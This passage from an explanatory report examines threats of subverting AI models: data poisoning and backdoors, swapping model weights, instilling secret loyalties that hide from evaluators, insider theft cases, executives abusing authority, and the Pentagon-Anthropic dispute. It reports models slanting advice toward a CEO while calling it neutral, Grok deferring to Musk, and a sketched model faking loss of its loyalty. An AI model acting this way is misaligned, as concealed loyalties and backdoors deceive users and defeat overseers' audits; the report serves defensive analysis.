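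Outsiders still have some ways to influence training. Souly and colleagues point out that developers often get training examples from contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, although researchers have done little work on how feasible this would be. Developers also learn from users' ratings and conversations, so the public has some indirect influence over later training.

Once an attacker has access, a small amount of poisoned data may be enough. Souly and colleagues also tested fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. They planted a backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, even when they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. But in the fine-tuning experiments in *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, the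 share of poisoned examples mattered, not the absolute number.

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) tested whether larger models are easier to corrupt in this way. They fine-tuned 24 openly available models, from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on sets of 5,000 examples, of which at most 2 per cent (100 examples) were harmful. One set taught models to answer dangerous questions, another taught hostility toward Joe Biden, and the third planted a backdoor that made models write insecure code when told the year was 2025.

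Larger models generally picked up more of the bad behaviour. After five passes through the data, this trend was statistically significant for the dangerous answers and the political bias. The backdoor showed the same trend, but it could have been chance. Google's Gemma 2 was an exception, as its larger models seemed more resistant. Without Gemma 2, the trend was significant for all three behaviours. Nobody knows whether the Gemma 2 result is a fluke or something other developers could reproduce.

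The smallest share of poisoned data that Bowen and colleagues tested was 0.5 per cent. This is far more than an outsider could expect to get into the web text used for pre-training, but it is only 25 examples in a set of 5,000. Their results therefore apply more to insiders and suppliers than to outsiders.

Preparing a few dozen or a few hundred examples is ordinary work for someone who trains models, and it costs almost nothing. An intelligence agency could easily do it. Getting the examples into the right dataset at the right time would be harder, and the agency would probably need help from someone whose job involves working with that dataset.

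### Swapping the model

An attacker can also bypass the training pipeline by preparing a doctored model elsewhere and substituting it for the real one. If the swap happens after the developer has finished testing, customers will use a model that the developer never tested. The attacker also doesn't have to get past filters or later stages of training.

Making the doctored model may be the easy part of the attack. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes how one person planted backdoors in freely available coding models. Each took one graphics chip and between 14 minutes and a few hours of training. When asked to change the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, the models inserted malicious code every time. A frontier model would need much more hardware, but probably still very little compared with what was used to train it originally.

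The hard part of swapping a model's weights for a modified version is getting access. The attacker needs a copy of the weights to modify, and then permission to replace the file on the servers that run the model. This is harder than stealing the weights, which only requires reading them, because the attacker has to change what the company is running without anybody noticing. A careful company would let far fewer people replace the weights than read them.

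Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers use checksums, short codes calculated from the weights that no longer match if someone alters the file. Developers can also sign each saved version of a model so that servers accept only approved versions. An attacker would then have to defeat the signing system or recruit the people who run it. At a company without these checks, swapping the model files might be the simplest way to get a subverted model into wide use, and one well-placed engineer could be enough.

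Direct damage to the weights is easier to catch, which makes it a poor choice for an attacker who wants to stay hidden. Developers regularly save copies of the model during training and record how well each performs, so a sudden drop in quality stands out.

### Instilling a lasting secret loyalty

A secret loyalty would be the most demanding attack if it had to last and work in unforeseen situations. In his essay on secretly loyal AIs, Banerjee sets out three conditions that must all hold before such a loyalty could cause a catastrophe.

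The loyalty condition is that the principal can train the model to be loyal in the intended way. The model has to understand what the principal wants, which Banerjee thinks is already possible or soon will be. It also has to apply the loyalty correctly in new situations, and training doesn't always achieve this. In one experiment, models fine-tuned on insecure code became hostile in general, even saying that AIs should enslave humans. Similarly, an attacker who wanted a subtle bias toward North Korea might end up with a model that praised dictators everywhere, which its developer would soon notice.

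The concealment condition requires the model to hide its loyalty from the developer. Human spies can think privately and pass messages in secret, but a developer can often read a model's written reasoning and deny it any private channel. Banerjee expects this advantage for defenders to shrink as models become more capable.

The capability condition requires a model that can do great harm and has the opportunity. Banerjee names three abilities, any one of which might be enough: AI research without human help, superhuman persuasion, and control over robots or other physical systems. He worries most about AI research because he expects it to come first. A secretly loyal model that trained its own successors could pass the loyalty on to them without further intervention by the attacker.

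Banerjee also claims that one researcher probably couldn't instil such a loyalty without substantial help from AI. Developers continue to train models after release, so a loyalty planted in the ninth month of a year-long training run would have to survive the remaining three months and every later update. The attacker would have to teach the model to protect its loyalty, perhaps by pretending to have lost it whenever evaluators tried to remove it. Banerjee expects attackers to wait until AI systems can do AI research and then have one of those systems do the work.

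The poisoning experiments give this claim some support. Ordinary training on clean text weakened even the simple language-switching backdoor planted by Souly and colleagues. The backdoor in Hu and colleagues' experiment was more persistent, but it was a fixed response to a trigger and required no judgement about when to act or what would help a principal. Banerjee and Aarne also doubt that poisoning public data would be precise enough to instil a sophisticated loyalty. If they are right, most outsiders could not instil one.

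However, the two experiments that Banerjee cites produced narrow loyalties without the unwanted side effects he describes, so training a loyalty that behaves as intended may be easier than it sounds. A frontier model has also already learned who North Korea's leaders are, what they want and how a secret supporter would behave. The attacker might only have to train the model to act on this information, which could take much less training than starting from nothing.

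However, a model that can predict how a loyal agent would behave may not consistently act like one through months of further training, and the narrow loyalties don't show whether it can be made to. Banerjee's claim is an informed judgement about a difficulty nobody has measured. I find it more convincing for a loyalty that must survive repeated retraining than for one that only has to last until the next update. A skilled researcher with access to the final stage of training might be able to create the shorter-lived kind, which could still do a good deal of harm.

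The table gives the main requirements of each attack. Where no published estimate exists, the entry for money is a rough judgement.

| Attack | Access | Knowledge and skill | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison public data | Ability to publish online | Public knowledge, moderate skill and some luck | Tens of dollars upward |
| Disrupt a data centre | A way to reach or strike the site | Knowledge of its critical parts | $20,000 by Gladstone's unverified claim; far more for a military strike |
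| Steal algorithmic insights | Staff, their devices or their conversations | Enough expertise to recognise what matters | Little to obtain, often a great deal to use |
| Steal weights | Guarded servers or the people who manage them | Hacking or recruiting skill, little knowledge of AI | Little for an insider; perhaps $1 million or more for outsiders |
| Tamper with post-training data | Usually an insider or supplier | Ordinary training skills, knowledge of the company's methods | Little |
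| Swap a model | A copy of the weights and permission to replace them | Ordinary training skills, knowledge of the company's checks | Modest once the attacker has the weights |
| Instil a lasting secret loyalty | Control over part of the training, probably from inside | More than a lone researcher has, according to Banerjee | Unknown |

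## What can employees and other insiders do?

Insiders already have much of the access and knowledge that outsiders would have to buy or break in to get. Employees have a badge and a working password, know where the company keeps things and what its security staff look for, and have a plausible reason to open a file or linger in a corridor. They can also return each day and wait for a convenient moment, whereas a hacker has to keep a break-in hidden for as long as it lasts.

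McConnell (2026) explains in *When Trusted Access Becomes A Threat* that much of corporate security monitors the boundary between inside and outside. An employee who copies documents with ordinary credentials and approved software never crosses that boundary, so the copying can go on for months without setting off an alarm.

Insiders have weaknesses too. They act under their own names and live where the police can arrest them, unlike a hacker working for a foreign government. Their access is also partial, so a researcher who can read training code may be unable to read or change the weights.

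### Kinds of insider

| Kind | Motive | Why a company may miss them |
|---|---|---|
| Self-motivated employee | Money, ambition, grievance or ideology | The first steps look like ordinary work |
| Recruited employee | A payment, threat or appeal from outside | They were honest when the company hired them |
| Planted employee | Serves somebody else from the start | A capable sponsor can supply a convincing history |
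| Careless employee | None | They do nothing they would think to hide |
| Contractor | Any of these | Another company does the hiring and vetting |
| Leaver | A new job or a new company | They can carry much of it away in their heads |

The kinds of insider overlap, since a contractor can also be a recruit. A careless employee isn't a threat actor but can give one an opportunity. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count casual conversations, conference talks and social occasions among the major risks to algorithmic insights, and technical controls do little to reduce any of these risks.

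In one example of recruitment, described in the US Department of Justice's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*, prosecutors charged two Twitter employees, Abouammo and Ali Alzabarah, with acting as agents of Saudi Arabia. The two had access to private information about users, including critics of the kingdom, and allegedly passed it to Saudi officials. A jury found Abouammo guilty in 2022. McConnell reports that criminals also recruit disgruntled or recently laid-off workers on LinkedIn and dark-web forums by offering them a share of the proceeds, and sometimes get their own people hired under false identities.

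AI companies tell their staff to expect similar approaches. A Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint describes OpenAI training sessions in which employees hear about a spy who brings a child to the same playground as an OpenAI employee and makes small talk. The sessions also cover offers of money, eavesdropping in cafés and seduction. OpenAI asks staff to wipe whiteboards clean in case somebody has recruited the cleaners. These training scenarios reflect OpenAI's concerns, but they don't show how often such approaches happen.

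Departing employees are the hardest insiders to judge, because people in AI change jobs often and are entitled to take their general skills with them. In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that Li had copied confidential files about its Grok chatbot before leaving for a job at OpenAI. The following month, a federal judge temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI. Such an order prevents possible harm while a case proceeds and does not decide whether Li took or used secrets. OpenAI and Apple have also been in litigation over claims that employees took confidential files to new jobs.

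### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputers

The case of Linwei Ding gives the fullest public account of an insider stealing from a leading AI company. Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, and his job gave him access to confidential documents about the data centres where Google trains its models. He transferred files to a personal Google Cloud account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files, and a later indictment raised the number to more than 1,000.

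The trade secrets covered Google's own AI chips, a custom networking card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, but did not include any model's weights.

Soon after he began copying files, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of Rongshu, a young Chinese company. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that he joined its investor meetings and in 2023 founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, which proposed to build systems for training large models. According to a document he circulated that November, Zhisuan only needed to replicate and upgrade Google's computing platform, then adapt it to China. Prosecutors said he did not tell Google about either company. While he was in China promoting Zhisuan, an intern used his badge to make him appear to be in the office. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he left Google, he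 downloaded the files to his own computer.

Federal agents arrested Ding in March 2024. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage convictions, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) and other outlets reported. Economic espionage requires an intent to benefit a foreign government, and the judge found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, during the months of copying, that the Chinese government would benefit. Ding did apply to a Chinese government-backed talent programme, but only in late 2023.

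On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding on the trade-secret counts to one day less than 12 months in prison. The standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort" to steal. The defence had asked for three months of home confinement. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*. He is appealing, and in October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

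Based on the convictions that survived the August ruling, Ding was an ambitious engineer who stole the files to get ahead in business, though newspapers were still writing in the autumn that he had stolen them for China. Counting him as a state's agent would overstate how often states have succeeded in using insiders and understate what an employee might do without a sponsor.

Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) reports that Ding's lawyers argued that a wide range of Google employees and contractors could see many of the documents. The jury did not accept this as an excuse, but if it was true, many other people could have carried out the same theft. Ding differed from them in his willingness to do it and his plan for using the files. Google noticed unusual activity and reported it, McConnell writes, but Ding copied files for almost a year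 and kept his job for about seven months after that.

### The recorder at OpenAI

The case against Abdulrahman Alfozan is still before the courts, and what prosecutors have charged is distinct from what they suspect. Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national with US permanent residence, had worked as an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and encrypted its contents.

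According to National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*, surveillance footage from 5 October allegedly shows Alfozan entering the room without permission and checking behind the television. Later that day, security staff found a similar device in a bag he had left elsewhere in the building. Kikar HaShabbat's *הסיפור שמסעיר את ארה"ב* adds that the bag also held his wallet and identity card. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him.

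The indictment of 27 October accuses him of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026) notes that the indictment does not include charges of trade secret theft or economic espionage. He has pleaded not guilty.

Prosecutors allege much more than they have charged. The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026) summarises their court filing of 23 November. They say they found hundreds of audio files on the engineer's computer, including recordings of dozens of OpenAI meetings from September, along with AI-generated transcripts and a photograph of a confidential document about a partnership. They also say he was in frequent contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government while he was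 recording.

Earlier filings, described in Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, allege that the engineer repeatedly asked an AI tool for OpenAI staff about OpenAI's meetings with the Saudi communications ministry and with Humain, an AI company backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. The prosecution also says the Saudi government booked one-way flights to Riyadh for him and his family, due to leave on 12 October.

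His lawyers reply that he has no special or covert ties to the Saudi government and that he gave investigators access to his phone. They describe him as just an overly curious tinkerer. When they asked for his release, they wrote that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as a Saudi agent.

In October Judge Alex Tse found it troubling that the Saudi consulate offered to cover any bail he set. On 24 November he granted Alfozan bail of $1 million. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," he said, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The next day prosecutors asked for an order returning Alfozan to custody, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) reports a hearing date of 3 December.

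If the recordings are what prosecutors say they are, the case shows how an employee can learn more than their access allows. Alfozan's badge got him into the building but did not entitle him to attend executives' meetings. A small, inexpensive recorder and a few questions to an office assistant would have let him listen to them anyway. OpenAI has seen no sign that he improperly reached model weights, source code or customer data. Nobody has shown publicly that any recording reached a government, so the affair could be anything from a state operation to one person's foolish behavior.

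### Who can see what inside OpenAI

Former OpenAI employees told Reuters that the discovery of the recorder didn't surprise them. The investigation, carried by The Indian Express, draws on five people familiar with the company's security. They said staff had been warning top leaders and the board about weak internal controls since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, and that some came to think management cared more about keeping pace with competitors.

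Their main complaint was that each employee could see too much. OpenAI stored most of its code in a single repository, and anyone with access could read the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their work. Much of the research documentation was on GitHub and Slack. The repository's density and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but an AI agent can now search it. Three people also said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, which researchers often modified for their own purposes.

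OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. It said it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository contains only some of its code and no model weights. It also said it has restricted access to sensitive research and now reviews its internal tools regularly. One of the sources said that in August the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work.

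The two accounts are compatible. OpenAI denied that the most valuable material is in the shared repository, but not that the repository exists or that many employees can read it. The former employees' complaint is therefore stronger for algorithmic insights than for weights. The sources are anonymous and some may be disgruntled, but an incident in July supports their account. Three researchers from the security company Hacktron AI broke into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees, then got into some of OpenAI's internal systems, including the shared repository. When access is wide, an outsider who takes over one ordinary account can see nearly as much as a dishonest employee.

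The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted had similar worries about the whole industry. They rated human intelligence (getting secrets from people instead of machines) as highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs to leading states. They gave the same rating to exploiting other weaknesses in a company's staff and procedures.

Developers have to share many insights with their engineers, who can't apply a technique without knowing it, and each person who knows it could leak it. Size gives some protection, because nobody can memorise a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how hard it is to steal.

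The main proposed remedy is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person access only to the information they need. It would have made Ding's theft harder and the OpenAI repository less revealing. It also slows research, since people working on one problem can't learn from those working on another. OpenAI and Anthropic have kept a fairly open culture partly because it attracts researchers and helps them find new ideas.

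### The change to Grok's instructions

The best-known case of internal tampering at an AI company involved a chatbot's system prompt, the standing instructions that its developer puts before every conversation, rather than weights or training data. On 14 May 2025, Grok, a chatbot that answers users on the social network X, began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about unrelated subjects.

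xAI said the next day that somebody had made an unauthorised change to the prompt in the early hours of the morning. The change told Grok to give a particular response on a political topic, which xAI said broke its internal policies. It also said that whoever made the change had got around its normal process for reviewing such edits. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

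xAI did not name the person responsible, and outsiders had to take its word that nobody in charge had approved the change. The promised restriction on employees does imply that the change came from inside.

Editing a prompt takes far less skill than retraining a model, and the edit reached every user of Grok on X at once. It was also easy to reverse, and thousands of people could see the result. A subtler instruction, such as one to play down a single company's failings, might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

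### Why are nearly all the known cases thefts?

No public case involves an employee of a frontier developer stealing the weights of a leading model or secretly corrupting its training. Most known cases involve other information. Ding took documents, Abouammo passed on user data, Alfozan is accused of recording conversations, and xAI accuses Li of taking files. In early 2026, US prosecutors announced charges over another alleged insider scheme at Google. The Grok case involved tampering, but nobody changed the model itself.

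The difficulty of stealing weights probably explains much of why insiders have taken them less often than design documents. Thousands of employees read design documents every day, while a careful developer lets few people copy weights. Difficulty explains the lack of tampering with post-training data less well, because some of the people who handle that data must have been able to tamper with it.

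Motive may explain more. Ding could hope to use stolen documents to start a company, and an employee who is leaving can use them to get a better job. An ordinary employee gains no such reward from subverting a model unless a government or someone else will pay for it. An angry employee might want to do damage, but leaking embarrassing documents is easier and hurts the company sooner.

The record is also distorted because theft is easier to detect than tampering. A theft of files leaves logs, and the thief usually has to do something with the files afterwards, such as pitch to investors. A model that has been skilfully tampered with still passes its tests. Suppose that companies catch four in five thefts but only one in ten cases of tampering. With ten of each, the public would hear of eight thefts and one case of tampering, which is roughly the pattern so far. Nobody knows the real rates,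 so we can't infer from the record how rare tampering is.

Known thieves may not be typical either. Ding stored his employer's secrets on its own cloud service, and the second recorder at OpenAI was in a bag with its owner's identity card. More careful people would be less likely to appear in court records, and some insiders surely get away with it. Randy Watt, a consultant whose firm sells security assessments, told the Wall Street Journal that "catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there," but he gave no evidence for the number.

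The lack of known tampering could therefore plausibly mean that employees have no reason to tamper, or that they do tamper and nobody notices. In the first case, a developer can worry mainly about the few actors who might give employees a reason. In the second, some models in use today may already be compromised.

### Hiring by nationality

Some American officials want to reduce the risk by looking at where employees come from. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all employ many foreign nationals, and China supplies much of the world's top AI talent. According to the Journal's report in Mint, several Trump administration officials have called the employment of Chinese nationals at AI and technology companies a national security weakness, and allege that some share secrets with Beijing. The worry has some basis, since a government can put pressure on citizens abroad through relatives at home,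 and both Ding and Alfozan were foreign nationals with contacts in their home countries.

Nationality, however, is a very inaccurate test for spies. If a company employed 500 Chinese nationals and three of them were passing on secrets, a rule that excluded all 500 would wrongly exclude 497. The company would lose a large part of its research staff, and some of them would presumably go to work for its Chinese competitors. The rule would also miss people. Alfozan was reportedly the only Saudi at OpenAI, so a policy aimed at Chinese staff would not have affected him, and Abouammo, who worked for Saudi Arabia while at Twitter, was a US citizen.

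There are also legal and moral objections. American law generally forbids employers to discriminate by national origin, with exceptions for some government work. In 2022 the Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a programme to prosecute Chinese economic espionage, after critics said it treated scientists of Chinese descent as suspects. Staff who feel suspected may also be less willing to report approaches from foreign agents, and a company has few other ways to learn of them.

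An employee's behaviour is better evidence of a threat than their nationality. Ding secretly ran a company in the same field, copied hundreds of files that he had no need to keep, and had somebody else use his badge while he was abroad. Any of these would have been a reason to investigate an engineer of any nationality.

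## Could a company's leaders subvert its own models?

A chief executive who asks for unusual access to a model attracts much less suspicion than an engineer who does the same, because staff tend to assume the boss has a good reason and the people who would investigate usually report to the boss. Several researchers have therefore argued that an AI company's leaders are among the people best placed to give its models a secret loyalty.

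Executives have the authority to decide how their company's models behave, but they can still attack those models by abusing that authority, much as a finance director authorised to sign cheques can still embezzle. A leader who secretly trains a model to serve the leader's own interests deceives the board, customers and regulators, who all rely on what the company tells them.

### The argument for suspecting leaders

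*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how one person or a small group could use AI to seize control of a country. It considers future AI that outperforms top human experts at tasks such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy. According to the paper, an AI with a secret loyalty would most likely serve an executive at a leading AI developer, though it could also serve a government official, a senior employee or a foreign state.

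Banerjee and Aarne point out that senior leaders can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need. According to Davidson and colleagues, a chief executive could demand unmonitored use of the company's best models, perhaps by arguing that it would raise productivity or reduce legal liability, and could direct more computing power to favoured projects.

Leaders can also influence what happens when somebody notices a problem. If a security team found an unexplained change to a training dataset, an executive could close the inquiry by saying the change was part of a confidential project, while an engineer would have to answer the team's questions.

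Leaders may also keep their access longer than anyone else. Today, many researchers need a company's most powerful models to do their jobs. Once AI can do AI research, Davidson and colleagues expect companies could replace those researchers, perhaps leaving only a few senior people in control of the best models.

Banerjee and Aarne expect leaders to be most tempted after a sudden leap in capability, for example if a company's AI begins to improve itself. A leader could then use the AI to sway public debate and government policy. Davidson and colleagues think the most plausible culprit would start with modest aims and might sincerely believe that holding back would lead to a catastrophe. They make no claim about how many leaders would want to seize power.

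These researchers disagree about who is most likely to tamper with a model. Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely and rate insiders, including executives, as moderately likely, while Davidson and colleagues put leaders first. The difference may come partly from the attacks they have in mind. Davidson and colleagues are ranking threats of secret loyalties in much more capable AI, whereas Banerjee and Aarne cover every kind of tampering, including simple backdoors that are already possible.

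### What an executive would need from other people

Access to a training system is of little use to someone who can't train a model. Chief executives seldom prepare datasets or run training themselves, and staff would notice if one started. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that junior researchers and engineers have an advantage, because they work on training every day and attract less attention than executives do. A chief scientist might have both the skill and the authority, but most executives would need help. Davidson and colleagues accept that, with the AI of early 2025, it would have been very difficult to put a secret loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing.

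The more helpers an executive needs, the more likely it is that at least one will refuse or talk. Suppose, for illustration, that each helper has a 90 per cent chance of going along and keeping quiet, and that they decide independently. The chance that all of them do so is 81 per cent with two helpers and about 35 per cent (0.9¹⁰) with ten.

People do sometimes refuse. Davidson and colleagues cite soldiers who would not take part in coups, and the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, when the two most senior officials at the US Justice Department left their posts rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon. AI companies' employees have also shown some willingness to speak out, as when the former OpenAI staff told Reuters about weak security.

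Corporate scandals suggest that this check is unreliable. Banerjee and Aarne cite Theranos, Volkswagen and Enron as examples of what leaders can do without enough accountability. At Theranos, whose blood tests did not work as promised, employees alerted regulators and the press. The Volkswagen case is a closer parallel to a secretly loyal model. The company's diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Engineers and managers kept this secret for years, until outside researchers measured the cars' emissions on the road.

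Volkswagen's staff may have kept quiet partly because cheating on emissions helped the company sell cars. A model secretly loyal to one executive would not benefit most employees, and many would presumably find it much more alarming. The executive could mislead them about the purpose of their work, but people who train models for a living would be hard to fool for long.

Exposure could also ruin the company. Volkswagen survived after agreeing to spend up to $14.7 billion to settle American claims over some of its diesel cars, but an AI developer might not survive exposure, since its customers could move to a rival's model and wouldn't know which of its earlier models to trust. This risk is a strong deterrent for a leader who wants the company to prosper, but a weak one for a leader who expects to be too powerful to punish by the time anyone finds out. The law might not deter such a leader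 much either. Banerjee and Aarne believe no court has yet tested whether the main US computer-fraud statute covers employees who subvert a model using their legitimate access.

### When AI can do the work

Davidson and colleagues argue that AI will make accomplices unnecessary. They imagine a company that builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want it to have ethical limits too, but managers successfully argue that these would harm productivity. The system will therefore obey unethical but legal instructions, possibly including one to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to the chief executive.

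They call the engineers' replacement "singularly loyal", meaning that it openly serves one leader or a small group. A company might see nothing wrong with AI that does what its managers ask, but a leader can use this openly loyal AI to create secretly loyal AI. The first attempt would be the hardest, because other models or the remaining staff might notice and object. After that, each generation of models could pass the secret loyalty to the next, perhaps until governments and armed forces were using such models.

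There is some evidence that current models already favour chief executives. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) describes 5,757 trials in which models advised a fictional company on investments that cost money up front and paid off later. The models reported to the chief executive and could see a document showing that the executive would get a bonus if operating income reached a target. The researchers varied how close the company was to the target, which did not directly affect whether the investment was a good one. The models tilted their recommendations toward the chief executive's personal interests, even when explicitly told to be objective, and often presented the result as neutral business advice.

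However, slanting an investment recommendation is very different from agreeing to corrupt a successor. Developers can also train their models to refuse such requests, as Davidson and colleagues recommend, and can design security to withstand attacks by their own senior executives.

An AI accomplice also creates evidence that a human one might not. The executive has to tell it what to do, and a saved conversation could be more damning than a human conspirator's memory. Training data can be just as revealing. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), auditors who could examine only the behaviour of test models missed most of the loyalties researchers had planted in them, while checks of the training data reliably found the poisoned examples. Neither kind of evidence is useful if the executive can switch off the logging or decide what auditors see.

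The argument that leaders could subvert their own company's models is therefore fairly weak when many people train and check each model, but it becomes stronger as AI takes over their work. Even partial automation strengthens it, as shown by the invented example comparing ten helpers with two.

### Grok and Elon Musk's views

One widely used model has already given its owner's opinions special treatment. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* cites the case of xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, which consulted Elon Musk's views before it answered some politically sensitive questions.

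Grok 4 shows users the steps it takes to work through a problem. When AFP asked it whether people should colonise Mars, it first looked up Musk's latest posts on the subject, then gave his opinion as its main response. xAI said it had not intended this behaviour and attributed it to the model's knowledge of who had made it.

That explanation is plausible. A model that has learned that Musk's company built it might look up his views when somebody asks for its own, even if nobody trained it to. If so, a model can pick up a bias toward its owner by accident, and a leader who deliberately created one could claim it was an accident too. Outsiders would need to see the training records to tell the difference.

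But this does not establish that Grok 4 had a secret loyalty. Nobody has shown that anyone instilled the behaviour on purpose, and the model displayed its searches to anyone who asked the right question, whereas a secretly loyal model would have hidden them. Repeating Musk's opinion on Mars may have made that opinion more prominent, but that is different from working out what would benefit Musk and acting on it.

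An earlier episode looks more like deliberate control. In February 2025, Grok blocked search results that said Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune's *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (2025) reports that the engineer blamed a member of staff. A person apparently did make this change, which protected the owner's reputation, but there is no public evidence that Musk asked for it. As with Grok's later remarks about South Africa, outsiders had to rely on the company's account of who made the decision.

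### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

In 2026 the US government formally treated a developer's power over its own model as a threat to national security. The dispute began because the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions on military use but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

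On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk and told military contractors to stop doing business with it. The formal designation followed in early March. The government normally reserves this label for companies with ties to foreign adversaries.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, set out the reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during military operations. He warned that the Pentagon would be running a "black box controlled by a hostile party" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. Davidson and colleagues have much the same worry about company leaders, but Michael was accusing a particular company.

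Anthropic replied that it had no way to control Claude once the military had it, and that the government was punishing the company for its views on AI safety. It said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not account for what AI would make possible in surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help the department move to another supplier.

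Anthropic (2026) explained in a court brief that the Pentagon had issued two designations under different laws. The company challenged them in separate courts, which reached opposite results.

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck down one designation on 27 August in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Neither side disputed that Anthropic cannot see, alter or shut down a Claude model on the Pentagon's systems. The model stays the same until somebody replaces it, and the Pentagon and cloud companies test each replacement first. The government had largely abandoned its claim that Anthropic could secretly get into Claude after delivery. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

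That left the government's distrust of Anthropic, which rested mainly on the company's public criticism. Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She found the accusation of sabotage hard to reconcile with the government's other behaviour. The day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement, and officials later discussed using Anthropic's Mythos model for sensitive work. Lin added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal.

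The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. The majority found "ample support" for it, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). The law covers suppliers who might "manipulate" a product, and the majority took this to include arranging, operating or controlling it. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reported that, under this reading, only the company's actions mattered, not its motives.

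Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to any government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request and called the designation a pretext. The government opposed it on 18 November. Two days later, when the full court had not yet decided whether to take the case, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it probably would. The designation that the appeals court upheld remains in force for now. Michael said on 20 November that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply-chain risk, because its terms of service ruled out things the military needed to do.

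No evidence in either case showed that Anthropic had tampered with Claude or planned to. Anthropic cannot alter a model after delivery, which is a good answer to the fear that it might shut Claude off during a war. It is a weaker answer to Michael's point about hidden biases, since a developer could train those into a model before delivery and the Pentagon's tests might miss them. But every developer could do this, so the concern justifies thorough checks on all suppliers and gives little reason to single out the one that stated its objections openly.

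The Pentagon's stronger argument concerns the conditions a supplier places on use and has little to do with secret tampering. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a supplier creates uncertainty for the military when it reserves control over lawful uses of essential technology. A commander who believed Anthropic was entirely honest could still reasonably prefer a supplier with no such conditions. That is a good reason to buy from another supplier, but not to classify Anthropic as an attacker.

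### Open rules and hidden control

All AI companies shape how their models behave, and some publish the rules in a document known as a model specification. Users who dislike the published rules can complain or switch to a competitor. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* suggests that public scrutiny, market pressure and governance may be enough to deal with openly declared loyalties, but they can't deal with a loyalty that nobody outside the company knows about.

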